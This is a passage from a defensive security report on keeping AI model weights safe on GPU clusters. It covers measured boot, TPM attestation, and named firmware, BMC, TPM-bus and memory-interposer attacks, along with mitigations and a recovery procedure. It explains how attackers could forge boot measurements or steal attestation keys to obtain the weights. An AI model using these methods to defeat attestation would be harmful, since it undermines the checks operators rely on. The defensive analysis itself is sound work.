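LKIM can run on the machine it measures, but a compromised kernel can then give it false data. Its developers prefer to run it in a separate virtual machine, where it reads the target's memory through the hypervisor. The attacker then has to also compromise the hypervisor or find a change that LKIM's rules don't cover. To use this setup, a company that runs inference directly on physical servers would have to add a hypervisor and run inference in a virtual machine with access to the GPUs.

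This arrangement doesn't work for a confidential VM, which is designed to stop the hypervisor from reading its memory. A monitor would have to run inside the VM at a higher privilege level than the guest's kernel, as Narayanan and colleagues' virtual TPM does on AMD processors.

*PDRIMA* reviews other places to run a monitor. On phones, Samsung checks the kernel periodically from TrustZone, an isolated part of Arm processors. SPROBES, a research system, uses TrustZone to prevent changes to kernel code rather than detect them afterwards. TZ-IMA moves IMA's measurement and appraisal into TrustZone. This protects the log and the comparison, but a compromised kernel can still leave out some new programs if the monitor relies on the kernel alone to report them.

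An isolated monitor can still have flaws. Researchers have found exploitable bugs in software that runs inside TrustZone, and *PDRIMA* therefore adds integrity checks there too. *PDRIMA* assumes that the hardware works correctly and that the isolated system started from an intact image.

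## When the firmware or the hardware is compromised

Firmware runs before the kernel, so an attacker who controls it can undo everything the kernel would later enforce. Whether a verifier can detect this depends on when the attacker took over. Malicious code can falsify measurements made after it starts running, but it can't remove those already in a PCR.

Suppose a node records its firmware as m1 and a genuine but flawed bootloader as m2. The bootloader should record the approved kernel as m3 and start it. An attacker who has exploited the flaw starts a different kernel and records m3 anyway:

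`P3 = H( H( H(0 || m1) || m2 ) || m3 )`

A healthy node produces exactly this value. Only m1 and m2 are accurate, so the verifier can reject the node only if one of them is missing from its approved list. For each flaw below, it therefore matters where the attacker enters the chain and what an earlier stage has already recorded.

### Old shims that Secure Boot accepted

The eleven signed shims that Microsoft has revoked run after the firmware has recorded itself. ESET, which found the shims, explains in *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) that attackers can bring their own copy of one, and the target only has to trust Microsoft's 2011 certificate for other companies' boot programs. Besides having flaws itself, each shim accepts further bootloaders, mostly versions of GRUB, that may have known flaws.

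According to the CERT Coordination Center, an attacker needs administrator rights or control of the boot process. On a conventional server, an intruder with root could copy an old shim to the boot partition and reboot. A rogue network-boot server could also supply an old shim.

Measured boot should expose this, provided that the verifier checks the right register. Let B and S be the values of PCRs 4 and 7 just before shim starts, and v the entry that a genuine shim adds to PCR 7:

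```
                 PCR 4             PCR 7
current shim     H(B || h_new)     H(S || v)
old shim         H(B || h_old)     H(S || v), with v recorded by the attacker
```

The firmware hashes shim before starting it, so the attacker can't keep the old shim's hash, h_old, out of PCR 4. But PCR 7 doesn't identify shim's version. If the same Microsoft certificate verifies both shims, the attacker can extend PCR 7 with the remaining expected measurements to reach the right value. A TPM that checks only PCR 7 before releasing a disk key would then release the key to the attacker.

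ESET reported the shims in February 2026, and Microsoft revoked them on June 9, three weeks later than first planned. Microsoft distributed the new dbx entries with its monthly Windows updates, which a Linux node doesn't receive, so administrators have to install them some other way. The CERT Coordination Center names `uefi-dbx-audit` as a way to check whether a Linux machine has the entries. A node whose db contains only the company's certificate rejects all eleven shims without any update.

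Company keys would also have blocked a similar group of programs disclosed nine days later. CERT Coordination Center's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) lists eleven diagnostic shells and one copy of GRUB that hardware makers themselves had signed. Each works only on machines that trust its maker's certificate. AMD no longer supports the product its shell belongs to, so it declined to assign the shell a vulnerability number.

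### A diagnostic shell inside the flash chip

Many manufacturers leave the UEFI Shell, a command line for diagnostics, in the firmware's flash chip. The shell can read and write physical memory, so firmware normally removes its boot entry when Secure Boot is on. CERT Coordination Center's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash* (2026) describes a bypass that Stas Lyakhov of the security company Eclypsium discovered. An attacker creates several boot entries for the shell, and at least one remains. A startup script can then overwrite the values in memory that control Secure Boot.

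GIGABYTE confirmed the flaw in the AMI firmware it uses and says the attacker needs root. Replacing the factory keys doesn't help here, because the shell is part of the firmware, and affected machines start it without checking a signature.

The firmware hashes the boot entries into PCR 1 before it starts any of them, so it records the extra ones too. EDK II, the open-source code on which most manufacturers base their UEFI firmware, also hashes the shell into PCR 4, although a manufacturer's version may behave differently. The firmware doesn't hash the startup script, because it treats the script as data. After the shell's entry, the script's author can control what the log contains. A verifier that allows only the company's unified kernel image in PCR 4 will reject the node, but one that checks only PCR 7 probably won't, because the firmware recorded the Secure Boot settings before the script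 changed them.

When the advisory appeared on September 8, 2026, AMI, Cisco, GIGABYTE and Insyde had confirmed that they were affected, out of 22 vendors listed. A variation of the problem affects Cisco's UCS servers. Insyde believes most of its customers are safe because they leave the shell out of the part of the firmware that runs unsigned. Intel and Phoenix were not affected. The advisory gave no status for the other 16, including Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Lenovo and Supermicro, so a company with their servers has to ask the vendor or test for itself.

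### A flaw in the network-boot driver

CVE-2026-97631, a flaw in EDK II's PXE driver, is more serious for attestation because it needs no access to the machine and enters the chain earlier. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker who can reach a machine while it boots from the network can overflow a fixed buffer by sending oversized error messages, without needing a password. The attacker can always crash the machine and stop the boot, but running code also requires knowing which firmware build the target has.

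Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a review system built on its Gemini models. An unreleased Anthropic model found it separately in early September, from the source code alone. Both companies trace the faulty calculation to April 2008. Since mid-2023, nobody had been responsible for the package that contains the driver.

Google's engineers also built a working attack. Their code repaired the damaged memory so that the machine kept running, then altered the firmware's signature checks. With Secure Boot still on, the firmware "booted an unsigned OS image without complaint", as one of them wrote.

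That demonstration defeats Secure Boot, but not necessarily measured boot. If the attacker changes only the signature checks, the firmware will still hash the unsigned system into PCR 4 and a verifier will reject it. But code that can alter one part of the running firmware can presumably alter another. It could record the approved bootloader's hash, start something else and write a matching log. It could then do the same for the kernel, starting an altered one that records false IMA entries. By this reasoning, the TPM would sign a quote containing the expected values, and the key service would release the key to the weights.

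A few measurements remain honest because the firmware makes them before it tries to boot from the network:

- PCR 0 identifies the firmware version, so a verifier can tell whether the node has the flawed driver. It should treat any network boot on such a version as unproven, even if everything else matches.
- The log for PCR 1 includes the boot order, which shows whether the node tries the network first. The verifier can check this one entry without predicting the register's final value.

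PCR 4 also records boot attempts, but the attacker can make that part of the log look like an ordinary start from disk. A late launch helps if the platform confines the firmware code that stays in memory. The attacker could prevent the late launch, but PCR 17 would show that it never happened.

The fix has existed since October 15, 2026, and a week later TianoCore, the project behind EDK II, published an advisory rating the flaw 9.5 out of 10. But each manufacturer has to build the fix into the firmware for each server model. HPE had done so for some models by mid-November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026). Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that deployed machines could remain unpatched for months. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI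 Boot Bug* (2026) found reports of exploit code in three public repositories but no reports of attacks.

### Why clusters are more exposed

A laptop may never boot from a network. Data centers routinely boot servers this way to install, reinstall and recover them, and many servers try the network first whenever they power on, according to MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026). On these servers, the flaw is reachable at every restart, though only for a short time.

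The attacker's hardest task is fitting the attack to the target's firmware build. Clusters also make this easier, because a GPU cluster may contain thousands of identical servers with the same build. Regular restarts remove an intruder from the kernel, but they also give an attacker on the boot network more chances. Even the crash is useful to an attacker who only wants to keep nodes out of service.

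In January 2024, the French security company Quarkslab had already published nine flaws in the network-boot code of the same EDK II package, under the name PixieFail.

| | PixieFail | CVE-2026-97631 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | IPv6 networking code | PXE driver |
| Attacker's position | On the local network, sometimes further away | Able to reach the machine during a network boot |
| Worst result | Code runs in the firmware | Code runs in the firmware |
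| Other results | Crashes, leaked data, false DNS answers | Crashes |
| Found by | Researchers at Quarkslab | AI models at Google and Anthropic, separately |

Quarkslab's *PixieFail* explains that the firmware verifies the downloaded boot program if Secure Boot is on. Both sets of flaws undermine that step, because the firmware has to process an attacker's packets before it has a program to verify. CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities in EDK2 NetworkPkg IP stack implementation* (2024) recommends that manufacturers move to HTTPS boot, which avoids the flawed PXE driver. But the firmware must obtain an address and open a connection before it can check the server's certificate, so an attacker can still reach flaws in the code that handles those steps.

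PixieFail also shows how long repairs can take. Manufacturers heard of it in August 2023. When the advisory appeared five months later, Intel's updates were still pending, and Insyde had held back fixes for two of the nine flaws until EDK II's developers agreed on them. Turning off IPv6 in the firmware would have avoided the vulnerable PixieFail code, but it may not be enough in 2026 because the faulty calculation is older than the driver's IPv6 support.

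Until fixed firmware arrives, a company can turn off network boot on nodes that start from disk. It can install new nodes on an isolated network with only the installation servers, then change the boot order and restart each node from disk before it attests. Nodes that always start from the network need that isolation permanently. The company must also separate these nodes from one another, so that an intruder with root on one can't send packets to another while it boots.

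### When the BMC is compromised

An attacker who controls a server's BMC can choose when the node restarts and can often make it boot from the network. Cloudflare explains that malware on the BMC can also persist on the server. *LightsOut*, a 2026 Black Hat presentation, lists earlier work going back to 2013, including a 2019 project that read a Dell host's memory from the BMC and malware from 2021 that lived in HPE's BMC firmware.

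What a verifier would notice depends on what the attacker does with the BMC:

| Action by a hijacked BMC | Evidence on the host |
|---|---|
| Writes altered host firmware | PCR 0 changes, or Boot Guard stops the boot |
| Writes an old, signed version of the firmware | PCR 0 changes to the old version's value |
| Starts the node from another disk | PCR 4 changes if the boot program differs |
| Restarts the node | The TPM's count of resets increases |
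| Reads or changes main memory on a running node | None |

The first row holds only if something other than the BMC makes the first measurement. Otherwise a clean PCR 0 proves little.

Attackers have had many ways to compromise BMCs. Binarly's *Old But Gold* (2023) described flaws in Supermicro's BMC software that let a remote attacker take over the BMC and then reach the host. In March 2025, Eclypsium published CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's widely used MegaRAC software that let anyone who could reach the management interface bypass the login. It received the maximum severity score of 10, and in June 2025 it became the first BMC flaw on the US cybersecurity agency's list of flaws that attackers are already using.

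Old flaws also persist for years. Network World's *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (2026) reported that researchers had found more than 36,000 BMCs on the open internet with a 13-year-old flaw in IPMI, a protocol for managing servers. A well-run AI company would not connect its BMCs to the internet, but the high number exposed is a sign that many owners neglect them. Isolating the management network doesn't help once an intruder is on it, and an attacker with root on the host can also often reach the BMC through the server's internal connections.

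### What a separate root-of-trust chip checks

Some servers have a separate security chip that starts before both the BMC and the main processor. Google's Titan and designs based on Intel's Platform Firmware Resilience work roughly like this:

1. At power-on, the chip holds the BMC and the main processor in reset.
2. It reads their flash memory and checks the signature on each firmware image.
3. If an image fails, it keeps that part in reset or restores a protected copy.
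4. It releases the parts, and on some designs continues to block unauthorised writes to the flash.

This fixes the weakness of having a BMC attest to firmware it can rewrite. It also stops malicious BMC firmware from persisting across a power cycle. The chip can sign a report of its own measurements, so a verifier can check the BMC as well as the host.

The chip checks firmware only when it loads, so it doesn't detect an attacker whose code exists only in the BMC's memory. It would accept firmware with the network-boot flaw, since the manufacturer signed it. It also accepts old signed firmware unless it enforces a minimum version.

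The check itself can also be flawed. In September 2025, researchers published two vulnerabilities in how Supermicro's BMCs validated new firmware, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198. The BMC used a table in the uploaded image to determine which parts to hash. An attacker with administrator access to the BMC could supply a false table, and the BMC would then hash the original contents but install altered ones. Supermicro released updates and said it knew of no attacks. A company choosing servers should therefore ask both whether a server has the chip and how the chip determines what to check.

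### Attacks on the TPM

So far the TPM has recorded whatever it received and signed it correctly. Someone who can open the server can attack the TPM or the wires leading to it.

A separate TPM often exchanges data with the processor without encryption, so an attacker can read a disk key from the bus when the TPM releases it. In 2024, a hardware researcher known as stacksmashing did this to a laptop in 43 seconds, with equipment worth less than $10. The laptop's mainboard had a convenient connector, and a server without one could take longer. If the node instead receives the disk key over the network, encrypted to a temporary key in its own memory, the disk key never crosses the TPM's bus.

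A device between the processor and the TPM can replace a measurement on its way to a PCR. The TPM then signs a genuine quote over false hashes. NCC Group demonstrated such a device, TPM Genie, in 2018. Since version 6.10, Linux can encrypt and authenticate its own exchanges with the TPM. This protection slows down IMA, so later kernels let administrators turn it off for PCR extensions. It can't cover measurements that the firmware made before the kernel started.

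**Resetting the TPM.** If the TPM resets while the node keeps running, its PCRs return to their starting values and an intruder with root can record a clean boot. Researchers did this in 2007 by briefly connecting the reset line to ground with a wire. In 2024, Mate Kukri found that software could trigger the reset on some Intel machines by reconfiguring the pin that drives the reset line, because the manufacturer's firmware had not locked it. On those machines, an intruder with root can carry out the attack without opening the case.

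A reset is harder to hide where hardware makes the first measurement, because ordinary software can't reproduce the starting value of PCR 0. A device on the bus might be able to. The TPM also counts the reset, so a company that keeps its own record of when it restarted each node can detect the false boot.

A firmware TPM has no external bus for an attacker to read, but its security depends on the processor that runs it. In 2023, researchers in Berlin extracted the secrets of AMD's firmware TPM by disturbing the processor's power supply at precise moments. They needed about $200 of equipment and two to three hours with the machine. AMD replied that physical attacks are typically outside the scope of its processors' security measures.

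### Reading encrypted memory from the bus

Confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the people who run the server. In autumn 2025, three research groups tested that protection with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its socket.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | DDR4 | Readable data from Intel SGX, and false launch measurements on AMD SEV-SNP |
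| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | The key that signs a machine's SGX reports |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Keys for signing TDX reports, and a signing key from a program in an SEV-SNP virtual machine |

SGX is Intel's older technology for isolating a single program. TDX still relies on it, because the quoting enclave that signs TDX reports is an SGX program.

Battering RAM uses an interposer that behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the processor's checks, and then redirects some memory accesses to a different location. An attacker can use this to capture encrypted data and put it back later. The processor still decrypts the old data because its encryption includes no check that the data is current.

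WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value, so the researchers could recognise repeated values without decrypting them. They recognised enough of the intermediate steps in the quoting enclave's signature computation to work out its private key. Besides physical access, TEE.fail needs root on the host, which a cloud provider or its staff may well have.

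The stolen key does more damage than the break-in, because an attacker can use it to sign a report for a virtual machine that doesn't exist, and the signature will verify against Intel's certificate. The attacker can do this on their own server, without entering the company's data center. A key service that accepts any genuine Intel processor would then send the attacker the key to the weights. TEE.fail also uses forged reports to defeat NVIDIA's confidential GPU mode, which relies on the virtual machine to check the GPU's report. The company can limit this by keeping a list of individual processors in buildings it trusts, as it would for its TPMs, and accepting reports only from those processors.

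Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope for their products, and announced no fixes. NVIDIA said that physical controls reduce the risk. Those answers match the vendors' documented threat models, but the guarantee is narrower than the phrase "confidential computing" suggests. Confidential computing protects a tenant from the provider's software and remote administrators, but much less from a technician with physical access to the server.

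The example node doesn't use a confidential VM, so the data an attacker reads from its memory bus may not be encrypted. The copy of the weights on the GPUs is harder to reach, because modern data center GPUs have their memory in the same package as the processor, with no socket for an interposer. For both copies, the practical defences are locked racks, cameras, tamper seals and a rule that nobody works on a server alone. Any node that someone has opened should lose its access to the weights until the company has inspected it.

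### Recovering a node with suspect firmware

An administrator can reinstall the system to deal with malware on a disk, but this is not enough if the firmware is suspect. The CERT Coordination Center notes in its advisories on the shims and the UEFI Shell that code from the early boot phase can sometimes survive a reinstallation. The network-boot attack runs in memory, so restarting on a safe network removes it unless the attacker has already changed something more permanent.

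The main difficulty is that suspect firmware can't repair itself reliably. It could report that an update succeeded and keep the old contents. The BMC and the host can each rewrite the other on many servers, so cleaning one at a time may achieve nothing. A careful recovery looks like this:

1. Disconnect the node from every network, including the BMC's, and revoke its certificates and access to the weights' key. Save the logs and a final quote before any restart.
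2. Remove the power completely, so that nothing survives in the memory of the BMC or the network card.
3. Rewrite the flash of both the BMC and the host before either can run. A root-of-trust chip can do this from a protected copy. Otherwise someone has to connect a programming device to the flash chips, then read the contents back and compare them with the manufacturer's image.
4. Erase the stored settings as well. Boot entries, Machine Owner Keys and the Secure Boot databases can all preserve an attacker's changes through a firmware update.
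5. Update the firmware of the network cards, storage controllers and GPUs, and compare their signed measurements where they provide any.
6. Install the system from an isolated network and enrol the node again with a new attestation key. The verifier should compare the first boot with the manufacturer's reference values, because the node's own earlier log may describe the compromised state.
7. Replace every secret the node held, such as disk keys, administrators' passwords and certificates for other services.

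If the manufacturer has not yet released patched firmware, the attacker can compromise the node again in the same way, so operators have to either deny the node access to the weights or disconnect it from the network that exposed it.

If a technician needs half an hour to reflash each server with a programming device, 5,000 servers take 2,500 hours, or more than a year for one person. Servers with a chip that restores the flash by itself only need to be restarted in stages, which may be the best argument for buying them. For a few machines, it can be cheaper to replace the mainboard. That also replaces a TPM soldered to it, so the company must remove the old endorsement key from its inventory, or someone could use the discarded board to impersonate the node.
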